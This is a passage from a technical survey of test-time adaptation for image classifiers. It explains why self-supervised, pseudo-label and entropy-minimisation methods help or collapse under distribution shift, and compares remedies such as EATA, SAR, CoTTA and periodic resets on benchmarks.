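Under these conditions, a step of size η = ε/(βG²) on the surrogate loss always lowers the task loss. The reason is a standard inequality for smooth functions:

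lₘ(θ − η∇lₛ) ≤ lₘ(θ) − η⟨∇lₘ, ∇lₛ⟩ + (β/2) η² ‖∇lₛ‖²

The inner-product term is the benefit of moving in a helpful direction, and the last term bounds the harm from moving too far. With the step size above, the benefit is more than ε²/(βG²) and the harm is at most half that amount, so the task loss falls by more than ε²/(2βG²). Sun and colleagues' proof also uses convexity, which the loss of a deep network lacks, but this inequality doesn't need it.

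An example model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at zero. Its task loss is ½[(a − 2)² + (b − 1)²], so the best parameters are (2, 1) and the task gradient at the start is (−2, −1). The table shows one step of size 0.1 on each of two surrogate losses.

| | Gradients agree | Gradients conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | ½[(a − 1)² + (b − 2)²] | ½[(a + 2)² + (b − 1)²] |
| Surrogate gradient at the start | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) |
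| Inner product with the task gradient | 2 + 2 = 4 | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| Parameters after the step | (0.1, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| Change in surrogate loss | 2.5 to 2.025 | 2.5 to 2.025 |
| Change in task loss | 2.5 to 2.125 | 2.5 to 2.825 |

The surrogate loss falls by the same amount in both cases, so an operator who sees only the loss can't tell whether the step helped.

Minimising even the helpful surrogate eventually raises the task loss. Repeated small steps move the parameters in a straight line towards the surrogate's minimum at (1, 2). The task loss falls to 0.9 at (0.8, 1.6), where the inner product reaches zero, and then rises to 1.0 at the surrogate's minimum.

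Sun and colleagues also worked out what makes the gradients agree in a simple linear model. Two heads, v for the main task and w for the surrogate, each give a weight to every shared feature. The inner product is then

eₘ eₛ (v · w) ‖x‖²

where eₘ and eₛ are the errors of the two predictions. It is positive if both predictions err in the same direction and the two heads weight the features in a similar way.

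*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* measured the inner product between a deep network's task and self-supervised gradients for all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Its correlation with the improvement from adaptation was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version. This is strong evidence that gradient alignment matters, but computing the task gradient requires the correct labels, so an operator can't check the alignment during deployment.

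Gandelsman and colleagues, two of whom co-developed the original method, call this explanation shallow. In their view, it replaces the unknown test distribution with another unknown, a self-supervised task whose gradients happen to correlate with those of the main task.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, still had to assume some alignment. Their condition applies to losses averaged over the incoming data, with ψ for the surrogate and ℓ for the task:

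⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

Here α is positive, and ζ allows for an imperfect surrogate. When ‖∇ℓ‖² falls below ζ/α, the right-hand side is negative and the gradients may conflict. The condition is therefore weakest when the model already does nearly as well as it can on the new data.

Zhou and colleagues count a model as recovered from a shift when its task loss is close to the task loss at the surrogate's minimum, even if other parameters would give a lower task loss. In the two-parameter example, the task loss at the surrogate's minimum is 1.0, although the lowest possible task loss is zero.

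### Reconstructing hidden parts of an image

Filling in missing pixels gives the network a more detailed target than an angle. Gandelsman and colleagues use a masked autoencoder, which divides an image into patches and hides 75% of them. An encoder f turns the visible patches into features, and a decoder g predicts the rest. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixels:

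lₛ = mean of (g(f(mask(x))) − x)²

For each test image, the method takes 20 gradient steps, each on 128 copies of the image with different random masks. The classifier then uses the updated encoder's features for the unmasked image. The method resets the encoder and decoder to their original parameters before the next image.

On ImageNet-C at severity 5, average accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.3%. Accuracy improved on all 15 corruptions, with gains ranging from 0.8 points for brightness to 19.1 for elastic distortion. It also improved on the five categories that rotation training had harmed.

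Part of the gain makes up for a weaker starting model. Fine-tuning the encoder for recognition would have given 34.4% accuracy without adaptation, but adapting that encoder by reconstruction then does harm, because it loses features that the classifier relies on and the decoder doesn't need. Gandelsman and colleagues avoided this by freezing the encoder while they trained the classifier. They also found that the results depend on the optimiser. Too many steps with AdamW reduced accuracy, whereas accuracy was still rising after 20 steps with plain stochastic gradient descent. This makes stochastic gradient descent safer in deployment, where there are no labels for deciding when to stop.

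The gains were much smaller on a natural distribution shift. Gandelsman and colleagues trained models to classify American yearbook portraits by gender, then tested them on portraits from a later period. In three experiments with different training periods, accuracy rose by 0.3, 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points.

They also offer a different theory of why adaptation helps. A frozen model is biased towards its training data, while a model trained only on one test image would be unbiased but very unreliable. They analysed a mixture of the two in a linear model, where the training data enter through their covariance matrix Σ:

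M(α) = (1 − α)Σ + α x̃x̃ᵀ

x̃ is the corrupted test input and α is its weight. The model makes its prediction from the main direction of variation in M. Under the theorem's assumptions, some α above zero gives a lower average error than α = 0, which leaves the model frozen. The theorem doesn't give the right α, so an operator still has to decide how far to adapt.

### Contrastive learning with feature alignment

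Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *TTT++*, showed that test-time training can fail even when a network learns the surrogate task almost perfectly. They trained a small network on artificial points in two crescent-shaped groups. The main task was to predict which crescent a point belonged to, and the surrogate task was to predict which side of a straight line between the crescents it was on. The network scored over 99% on both. Liu and colleagues then moved and rotated all the points. In one severe case, plain test-time training pushed the decision boundary further from the correct position.

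They derived a formula for the worst outcome of such overfitting. Suppose that adaptation continues until the features contain nothing about the main category except what the surrogate label reveals. If the features otherwise keep their training distribution, accuracy on the main task is

Σₛ P(s) Σₘ P(m | s)²

where s runs over the surrogate labels and m over the main categories. With two categories and a surrogate label that matches the correct one 90% of the time, accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. With 70% agreement it is 58%. The software picks a rotation angle without regard to the category, so with ten equally common categories the formula gives 10%, the same as guessing. Rotation training can therefore help only if it stops well before this limit.

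TTT++ makes two changes. It replaces rotation with contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to match the pairs. For copies i and j of the same image, with B images in the batch, the loss is

lₛ = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(hᵢ, hₖ)/τ) ]

where h is the output of the self-supervised branch, sim measures the similarity of two outputs, and τ is a constant. The sum covers the other 2B − 1 copies in the batch. Minimising the loss brings the two copies of an image together and pushes copies of different images apart.

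The second change keeps the features near those that the classifier learned to use. After training, the developer stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features. During deployment the method adds a penalty

‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²

where μ′ and Σ′ come from recent test images. It applies the penalty both to the shared features and to the outputs of the self-supervised branch. In the crescent experiment, these changes raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

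The table gives Liu and colleagues' error rates on two corruption benchmarks, on CIFAR-10.1, and on VisDA-C, where models are trained on computer-rendered objects and tested on real photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 29.1% | 61.2% | 12.1% | 58.7% |
| Rotation | 14.3% | 40.4% | 11.0% | – |
| Tent | 12.6% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 42.7% |
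| SHOT | 14.7% | 38.1% | 11.1% | 25.0% |
| Feature alignment alone | 11.9% | 35.8% | 12.1% | 39.6% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 10.7% | 36.9% | 9.7% | 25.7% |
| TTT++ | 9.8% | 34.1% | 9.5% | 22.5% |

Feature alignment accounts for much of the gain on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10.1, it produced no gain by itself and added only 0.2 points to the gain from the contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss can steer adaptation wrongly because it treats every other image as different, even those of the same category. In a batch of 256 images from ten equally common categories, about 25 others share each image's category, and the loss pushes them away too. Average error can also hide harm to one category. On VisDA-C, the contrastive loss alone raised the error on cars from 30.6% to 37.0%, and it was still 31.7% with TTT++.

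Estimating the feature covariance takes many images. For fog on CIFAR-100-C, feature alignment on batches of 64 had an error of 40.3%. Keeping the features of the last 16 batches lowered the error to 36.0%, which was also lower than with single batches of 256.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label needs no extra task. The model's most probable category, ŷ, becomes the target, and the loss is

L = −log p(ŷ)

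This is the ordinary classification loss with ŷ in place of the correct answer. Suppose there are two categories and the model gives "dog" a probability p above one half. A step of size 1 on this loss raises the log-odds of "dog" by 1 − p. At p = 0.55 the increase is 0.45, nine times the increase from an entropy step. At p = 0.82 it is 0.18, slightly less than from an entropy step. Pseudo-labels therefore give the most influence to the least certain predictions, so many methods ignore predictions below a confidence threshold.

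Wang and colleagues tuned a threshold for pseudo-labelling and compared the result with Tent. Pseudo-labelling had an error of 15.7% on CIFAR-10-C and 41.2% on CIFAR-100-C, slightly better than updating the normalisation statistics alone but 1.4 and 3.9 points worse than Tent. Pseudo-labels may be more useful alongside other losses. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) filters out some pseudo-labels and trains on the rest, and on CIFAR-10-C this consistently improved a method that also aligned features.

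Many methods take the pseudo-labels from a teacher, a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. After every update to the adapting model's parameters θ, the teacher's parameters θ̄ move slightly towards them:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ

With m = 0.99, the original model still has a weight of about 37% in the teacher after 100 updates, so a few bad updates have little immediate effect on the targets. But the teacher starts with the same mistakes as the model it teaches, so averaging can't correct them.

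*Open-World Test-Time Training* (2024) reports that in streams that also contain unfamiliar categories, some classes start out badly classified and get worse during adaptation. But classes with high initial error don't always get worse. SHOT combines entropy terms with pseudo-labels based on distances between features. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on VisDA-C, it reduced the error on people from 95.9% to 20.0%, but only from 99.0% to 87.0% on knives. Photographs of people may already have formed a distinct group in the features, even though the model misclassified them.

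### Agreement between views

Another possible target is the model's prediction for a second view of the same input. MEMO uses this idea when it makes the predictions for several altered copies of an image agree. *TTAPS* (2022) compares two copies, a and b, through prototypes, which are reference points that the model learns during training. The network matches each copy to the prototypes and then has to predict that match from the other copy:

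L = −Σ qₐ log p_b − Σ q_b log pₐ

Here q is a copy's match to the prototypes, p is the network's prediction of the other copy's match, and the sums run over the prototypes. This method can work on a single image because, unlike a contrastive loss, it doesn't need other images for contrast. It outperformed many related methods on almost all the benchmarks tested.

The two views can also come from inside the network. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Synchronizing Task Behavior*, studied models that produce several outputs at once, such as the depth and the type of object at each point in an image. With a single auxiliary task, the outputs reached their best accuracy after different numbers of steps, so no stopping point suited them all. Their method, S4T, adds a branch that predicts every output from partly hidden features. During deployment, the loss is

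L = Σᵢ Lᵢ(branch prediction i, main prediction i)

The branch has to fill gaps in the features for one output using the features for another, which links the outputs during adaptation. S4T outperformed earlier test-time training methods on three sets of image tasks. It assumes that the relations between the outputs stay roughly the same after the shift.

Agreement between the two views can mislead, because the loss is just as low when the model gives both the same wrong answer as when it gives both the right one. The loss can also penalise correct predictions if the alteration changes the meaning of the image. For example, mirroring a sign that points left makes it point right, so a driving model should not give both versions the same label.

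### Entropy compared with self-supervised tasks

Unlike entropy minimisation, most self-supervised methods need a change to training, which Xiao and Snoek note adds computation. But entropy minimisation needs predicted probabilities, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that outputs a single number, such as a distance. Rotation and reconstruction losses don't depend on the form of the main output.

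Entropy and self-supervised losses also use different information. Entropy is computed only from the model's predicted probabilities, so it isn't affected by anything in the image that those probabilities leave out. A rotation loss compares the model's output with the rotation applied to the image, and a reconstruction loss compares it with the original image. These targets are always correct, but they may be irrelevant to the main task.

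Wang and colleagues used this possible irrelevance as an argument for Tent. They point out that entropy measures the predictions for the main task, while a proxy task has no direct connection to the main task. Too much progress on the proxy could interfere with the main task, as in the last part of the two-parameter example. A developer therefore has to choose a compatible proxy, design a network for it, and balance the two losses.

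Liu and colleagues accept that interference happens but show that a better proxy and a limit on feature drift can outweigh it. TTT++ had a lower error than Tent on all four benchmarks in the table. The CIFAR-10.1 results are the most informative, because Tent increased the frozen model's error while even plain rotation reduced it. Liu and colleagues suggest that Tent did poorly on VisDA-C because it can change so few parameters. That can only be part of the reason, since Tent's error on this type of shift was still 39.6% when Wang and colleagues let it update almost the whole network.

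Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) measured the interference directly in *CTA*. They trained a conventional network with a shared encoder, then adapted it to CIFAR-10-C with a contrastive loss. After 20 passes over each batch, the average distance between the network's features and those its classifier had learned to use rose from 83.0 to 107.5. This supports Wang and colleagues' concern about the conventional design.

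CTA addresses the problem before deployment by training separate encoders for recognition and the contrastive task, then training the contrastive encoder to match the recognition encoder's features. During deployment, the original classifier uses the contrastive encoder's features, and the contrastive loss updates that encoder. The corresponding distance fell slightly, from 192.1 to 190.4, although it was much larger to begin with.

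CTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 87.42%, compared with 65.99% for the frozen network and 81.52% for TTT++. The advantage over TTT++ is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues had reported 90.2% for TTT++, starting from a frozen model that was about five points better. The gain from matching the encoders is clearer, since CTA's accuracy was 82.94% without that step. Barbeau and colleagues compared CTA only with other self-supervised methods, so their results don't show whether it beats the best recent entropy methods.

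A developer can also make compatibility part of the training objective. Xiao and Snoek describe several methods that simulate adaptation during training by taking a step on the self-supervised loss, measuring the main-task loss afterwards, and adjusting the starting parameters to reduce it. In some applications, the self-supervised task can also be closer to the main task, such as predicting the action that led from one observation to the next in robots, or the next word in language models.

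The alignment problem also applies to entropy. In Zhou and colleagues' theory, entropy is another surrogate whose gradient may or may not agree with the gradient of the task loss. Their analysis also implies that a batch of correlated inputs may be no more informative than a smaller batch of independent ones, which makes the surrogate's gradient noisier.

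## How adaptation collapses on a stream it does not influence

A model can collapse even when its predictions have no effect on the data it receives. In every experiment in this section, the researchers fixed the stream in advance, so the harmful feedback runs only between the model's predictions and its parameters.

Some papers call a model collapsed as soon as it is less accurate than the frozen model. We keep the narrower meaning here, because a model can be less accurate than the frozen one and still give varied answers.

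### From a small excess to a single answer

Suppose, in a larger version of the earlier shared-shift example, that there are 50 photographs of dogs and 50 of cats, and fog makes ten of the cats look like dogs. The classifier gives 60 photographs log-odds of 1.5 for "dog" and the other 40 log-odds of −1.5, so it is right 90% of the time. Adaptation can change only a shift b, which starts at zero and raises every photograph's log-odds by the same amount. Each of the 60 exerts a pull of 0.224 on b towards "dog", and each of the 40 exerts an equal pull towards "cat", so the average pull is 0.045 towards "dog".

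| Shift b | Labelled "dog" | Accuracy | Average entropy | Average pull towards "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90% | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 60 | 90% | 0.426 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 0.345 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 100 | 50% | 0.226 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 100 | 50% | 0.060 | 0.046 |
| 7 | 100 | 50% | 0.012 | 0.010 |

At first entropy falls without changing any answer, which looks like progress. The shift also makes the predictions for the 40 cats less certain, which weakens their gradients towards "cat". At b = 1.5 the model rates "cat" and "dog" equally likely for these images, and beyond that point their gradients also favour "dog". All 100 gradients now point the same way, and the average gradient is more than twice as large as it was at the start. Once nearly every prediction is certain, the gradients fade and the model stops changing, with very low entropy and an accuracy of 50%. In a real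 batch the cats would have different log-odds, so they would switch to "dog" one after another, each adding to the majority.

Gradients in a real network show the same pattern. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 with group normalisation to images with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the predictions converged on one class while the gradient norm suddenly rose and then fell almost to zero. At severity 3, the gradient norm stayed in a steady range and the model kept working.

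*CAMA* (2026) contains a proof of why the last stage is so hard to escape. Suppose that every prediction in a batch ranks the same category first, and that the batch has average entropy L. The average probability of that category is then at least

exp(−L)

because no prediction can have a largest probability below exp(−H), where H is its own entropy. At L = 0.5 the category has at least 61% of the probability, and at L = 0.1 at least 90%. An entropy step on the scores also widens the leading category's lead, so it stays in first place.

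That proof starts from a batch in which every input gets the same predicted label. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) covers the earlier stage, for models that label each pixel of an image as object or background. It shows that a large enough majority of background pixels pulls a shared update towards "background" if the pixels respond to the parameters in similar ways. The less similar their responses, the larger the majority has to be, so imbalance alone doesn't guarantee collapse. The table above is an extreme case because every photograph responds to b identically.

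### Class clusters that merge before adaptation starts

The first excess can come from the distribution shift itself. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained tumour classifiers on tissue slides from one hospital and adapted them to slides from another. They measured final accuracy on a fifth of the new slides, held out from adaptation. They also tested on ImageNet-C. The table shows how often the network predicted one over-represented category before and after entropy minimisation.

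| Shift | Category | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Fog probably looks enough like steam to move the features of many pictures into the region that the network classifies as geysers. In the failed hospital transfer, more than half of the tumour images had crossed into the region for normal tissue before adaptation began.

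Entropy minimisation then makes this worse, because Tent leaves the final layer and its decision boundary fixed. Images with similar features get similar gradients, so the loss moves a merged group of tumour and normal images together, away from the boundary and closer to each other. Each step makes the tumours in that group harder to separate from the normal tissue. But a moderate excess can also shrink, as it did at hospital 4, where there was presumably still a gap between the tumour and normal images.

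Much of the evidence for merging consists of two-dimensional plots of the features, which can distort distances. A stronger test is whether removing the excess prevents collapse. Nielen and colleagues multiply each image's entropy by

1 / (K · P(ŷ))

where K is the number of categories and P(ŷ) is the share of recent predictions that went to the image's predicted category. With 85% of predictions on "normal", a "normal" prediction has a weight of 0.59 and a "tumour" prediction 3.33, so the two groups contribute equally. In the example with dogs and cats, these weights would cancel the initial pull exactly.

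Across all pairs of hospitals, a frozen ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 87.4%, Tent 87.9% and the reweighted loss 96.5%. Despite this average, Tent's accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing, on a substantial fraction of the pairs. The reweighted loss had no such failures, which is good evidence that the initial excess caused the collapses on these slides.

About half of the slide images in this dataset show tumours, which suits a method that gives both categories equal influence. In a screening clinic, where tumours are rare, the same weights would magnify every false alarm. Nielen and colleagues acknowledge that imbalanced streams can spoil their estimate of the share of predictions in each category. On ImageNet-C pictures sorted by category, a vision transformer using their default setting reached 42.2%, compared with 53.0% for Tent.

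### Equal entropy, unequal accuracy

Even without collapse to a single answer, minimising entropy can leave the final accuracy undetermined, a problem known as underspecification. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* reports five DeYO runs, including the two described earlier, with final entropies between 0.241 and 0.249 but accuracies from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was the second least accurate, so entropy would have been a poor way to choose between them.

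The five runs ended about equally far from the original parameters, at distances of 0.88 to 0.95, but were typically about 0.5 apart from one another. The proposed remedy is to adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters at once, penalise them for becoming too similar, and combine their predictions. With one image at a time, this raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points over existing methods. Combining the copies reduces the reliance on any one solution, but it requires adapting every copy and still doesn't identify which solution is right.

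### Streams that trigger collapse

Niu and colleagues ran Tent on three kinds of stream that are common in practice but rare in benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, first for the frozen model and then for Tent.

| Stream | ResNet-50, batch normalisation | ResNet-50, group normalisation | Vision transformer, layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 18.0% → 0.1% | 30.6% → 21.5% | 29.9% → 47.7% |
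| Sorted by category | 18.0% → 2.1% | 30.6% → 22.0% | 29.9% → 47.3% |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 18.0% → 2.3% | 30.6% → 13.4% | 29.9% → 16.5% |

**Batches of one.** A model that gives all 50,000 pictures the same label out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 0.1%. This kind of collapse also happens without batch normalisation, so the poor estimates batch normalisation gets from a single picture can't be the whole explanation. In *REALM*, Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023) took a network with group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch, and adapted it to noisy CIFAR-10 pictures one at a time, using Tent and a version of MEMO that keeps its updates. A few early pictures had a very high loss, and both methods soon predicted the same category for every input. In a batch of one, no other picture can offset a bad gradient, and the model is also updated 64 times as often as it would be on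 the same data in batches of 64.

Niu and colleagues built a stream in which categories arrive in blocks. They divided it into 1,000 periods of 100 pictures, with a different category dominating each period. In the most extreme version, every picture in a period belongs to the same category. The excess of one category then comes from the order of the pictures, without any merged clusters. Batch normalisation makes this worse because it now subtracts the average of one category. Test-time training with rotation also lost some accuracy as the imbalance grew, but much less than Tent.

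Schneider and colleagues found that new batch statistics help little when a batch mixes corruptions. But even the vision transformer, which doesn't normalise over the batch, failed on the mixed stream at severity 5. At severity 3, Tent raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%. The mixed stream had 750,000 images, 15 times as many as a single corruption, so its length may have contributed to the failure as much as the mixing.

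The transformer's averages in the first two rows are good, but its accuracy collapsed on some individual corruptions. With pictures sorted by category, Tent raised its accuracy on Gaussian noise from 9.4% to 32.7%, but lowered it on shot noise, a very similar corruption, from 6.7% to 1.4%. Accuracy on snow and frost fell by about half. The results also depend on details of the implementation. Nielen and colleagues ran their own version of Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and its accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the frozen network's on all three kinds of stream.

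In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called CCC to test adaptation on long streams of slowly changing corruptions. Each picture has two corruptions, and one fades out as the other grows stronger. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on every combination of corruptions and severities, then chose paths along which it stayed near 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each run has 7.5 million pictures, or about 117,000 updates with batches of 64. On CCC-Easy, Tent's average accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 34.1% for the frozen network. Updating the normalisation statistics alone gave 42.6%, so the damage came from the parameters Tent learned.

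A small theoretical model in the same paper, with one normalisation layer and one linear layer, reproduces both outcomes. Accuracy rises and then either levels off or collapses, depending on the noise in the data. The weights keep growing throughout, as they do in a real network. In the real network, however, this growth became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed, so the size of the weights could not have been used to detect the collapse early.

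### Why shuffled benchmarks hid the problem

The usual protocol removes most of these triggers. Each batch is large, contains one kind of corruption, and has its categories in random order. Many experiments also restore the original model at the start of each corruption, which is the right time for a reset.

Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests were also short, with 50 updates per condition, and could easily have stopped before any decline. In Press and colleagues' experiments on single corruptions, EATA without its anchor to the original weights reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The two studies used different networks and data, however.

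Joining the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into one stream of 750,000 pictures revealed Tent's collapse, but this test can miss collapse in other methods. EATA without the anchor reached 43.8% accuracy on the joined stream, far above the frozen network's 18.0%, but only 1.1% on CCC-Medium, where the frozen network reached 17.3%. The joined stream's difficulty also jumps from one corruption to the next, which makes a gradual decline hard to see.

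Averages over a whole stream can hide when the failure happened. One of the baselines in Han and colleagues' experiments trained a vision transformer on its own pseudo-labels through 15 corruptions in turn. Its error was lower than the frozen model's on each of the first nine, so it would have looked clearly successful in a test that ended with the ninth, frost. Its error then reached 93.8% on the tenth, fog, and 98.5% on the eleventh, a change in brightness on which the frozen model's error was 26.4%. The adapted model never recovered.

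### Filtering updates and anchoring the weights

EATA's confidence filter accepts only predictions whose entropy H is below a threshold H₀, usually 0.4 × log 1000 ≈ 2.76 on ImageNet, and gives them a weight of

exp(H₀ − H)

so a nearly certain prediction counts almost 16 times as much as one just below the threshold. On its own, this would favour confident mistakes. The similarity filter counteracts this by comparing each prediction with a running average of earlier ones. If the model has recently predicted mostly "geyser", further geysers no longer affect the parameters. EATA also adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights, which is larger for the weights that mattered most on a set of 2,000 ordinary pictures.

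The anchor matters a great deal over long periods. On CCC-Medium, it raised EATA's accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%. But it slightly slows useful adaptation, and on the shorter joined stream EATA was two points better without it. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, EATA reached only 38.5% even with the anchor, below the frozen model's 42.0%, and Press and colleagues couldn't fix this by strengthening the anchor.

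Filtering also has drawbacks. Seto and colleagues point out that EATA processes each image only once, so a discarded image never contributes. With batches of one, this can slow the start of adaptation and leave some categories out of the updates. In Dip and Etemad's tests with batches of four, EATA's error on CIFAR-100-C was 90.15%, almost twice the frozen network's.

Niu and colleagues built SAR after observing that images with very large gradients set off the collapse. Limiting the length of the gradient directly didn't work well, because a strict limit nearly stopped adaptation, a loose one allowed collapse, and the right value differed between models and corruptions. SAR uses an entropy threshold instead, since entropy has a known range, and this removes some of the images with large gradients.

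For the pictures that remain, SAR looks for a flat region of the loss, where a bad step changes little. It replaces the entropy H(θ) with the worst value nearby:

max H(θ + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

SAR takes a small trial step in the direction that increases entropy, ε = ρ ∇H / ‖∇H‖, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the parameters from before the step. If the moving average of the entropy becomes extremely small, which is typical of a collapsed model, SAR restores the parameters from before adaptation began.

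On pictures sorted by category, how much each part of SAR helped depended on the network. For the ResNet-50 with group normalisation, average accuracy was 24.6% with plain entropy, 31.7% with the filter and 37.0% with flat minima added, and the reset made no difference. For the vision transformer, the corresponding figures were 47.6%, 53.1% and 54.5%, and the reset raised accuracy to 58.2%. Almost all of the reset's gain came from snow and frost, where the model had collapsed despite the other two parts. SAR took 115 seconds to process 50,000 pictures, while Tent took 110 seconds and MEMO took more than 15 hours.

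### Averaged teachers, balanced memories and ranked entropy

CoTTA trains a student to match the predictions that an averaged teacher makes on altered copies of each picture. At every step it also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values, so each weight is reset about once every 1,000 steps.

The averaged teacher delays collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. With the usual averaging coefficient of 0.999, the original model's weight in the teacher is less than 0.01% after 10,000 updates. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their mistakes, so the next student trains on worse targets.

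To isolate this effect, Sójka and colleagues removed the random restoration and all other safeguards, and compared an averaged teacher with one whose weights never change. The table gives the student's accuracy on one pass through ImageNet-C, on 20 passes, and on CCC.

| Training loss and teacher | One pass | 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| CoTTA's loss, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
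| CoTTA's loss, fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive loss, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive loss, fixed teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

The choice of teacher hardly matters after one pass, but it determines whether adaptation succeeds after 20. *CLIPTTA* (2025), a study of models that match images to text, claims that the gradients of its contrastive loss shrink as predictions become more unequal, which slows adaptation before collapse, whereas entropy minimisation keeps reinforcing the most frequently predicted class. The table uses a different contrastive loss, but its results show that a contrastive objective is not enough to prevent collapse when its teacher deteriorates.

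A fixed teacher also limits how far the student can improve. With batches of 64, the complete version of CoTTA reached 52.8% over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, the best result of any method in the comparison. Fixing its teacher reduced this to 35.4%. On CCC, however, fixing the teacher raised the result from 8.3% to 26.3%. An operator who doesn't know how long or varied the stream will be has no good way to choose between the two versions.

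NOTE (2022) and RoTTA (2023) deal with categories that arrive in blocks. Each keeps a small memory of recent inputs, limits how many it stores for any one category, and adapts on the memory instead of the latest batch. If the last 200 pictures all show geysers, the memory still contains some dogs and trucks from earlier. Because there are no labels, the balance depends on predicted categories, so a picture mistaken for a geyser takes up a place meant for a real one.

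Over 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the frozen model, but on ImageNet-C it reached 13.2%, below the frozen model's 18.0%. One likely reason is that its small memory can represent ten categories but not 1,000. RoTTA also uses an averaged teacher, and fixing the teacher raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C to 32.9%.

REM, introduced earlier, uses masked pictures to make the fall in entropy more gradual. It hides the parts of the picture that the transformer attends to most, in increasing proportions. For every pair of versions i and j, where j has more hidden, it adds two losses:

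cross-entropy between prediction j and prediction i, with i held fixed

max(0, Hᵢ − Hⱼ + m), with Hⱼ held fixed

The second loss is zero once the fuller picture's entropy is lower by at least the margin m. Entropy therefore falls indirectly, and only as fast as the model learns to fill in what the mask hides. But a model that gives every picture the same confident answer also satisfies the first loss, so REM makes collapse less likely but does not rule it out. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested REM on CCC with a vision transformer. REM was 11 to 16 points better than the frozen model on the Easy and Medium levels, but on Hard it averaged 10.97%, below the frozen model's 14.83%, and its results varied greatly between runs.

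### Periodic resets

RDumb uses EATA's loss and filters without its anchor, and resets all parameters to their original values every 1,000 steps. It does not need to detect collapse, because little harm can build up between resets.

Press and colleagues found that RDumb matched or beat every more elaborate method they tested. On the joined ImageNet-C stream, RDumb reached 46.5% accuracy and EATA 41.8%. On the three levels of CCC, RDumb scored 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6%, compared with 48.2%, 35.4% and 8.7% for EATA, the next best method. Across nine network designs, RDumb beat EATA on seven, by 4.5 points on average, and was 0.25 points behind on the other two.

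Resets lose little accuracy here because the model adapts quickly. If it needs about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy and then declines slowly, it stays near its peak for most of a 1,000-step cycle. The exact interval isn't critical either. On corruptions set aside for tuning, accuracy was 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, though it fell to 42.1% with resets every 125.

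### Resets against newer methods

Newer methods outperform RDumb's fixed reset schedule, mostly by staying close to the original weights more selectively. Lim and colleagues reran many methods on CCC with a ResNet-50. ROID, a 2024 method, continually mixes the original weights back into the adapted ones, which resembles a very small reset at every step. ASR, their own method, resets part of the network when it detects a risk of collapse. ETA is EATA without the anchor.

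| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.89% | 16.87% | 1.27% |
| ETA | 43.24% | 19.03% | 0.32% |
| ETA with periodic resets (RDumb) | 49.47% | 39.42% | 9.77% |
| EATA | 49.52% | 39.19% | 0.82% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.20% | 41.88% | 17.10% |
| ROID | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |

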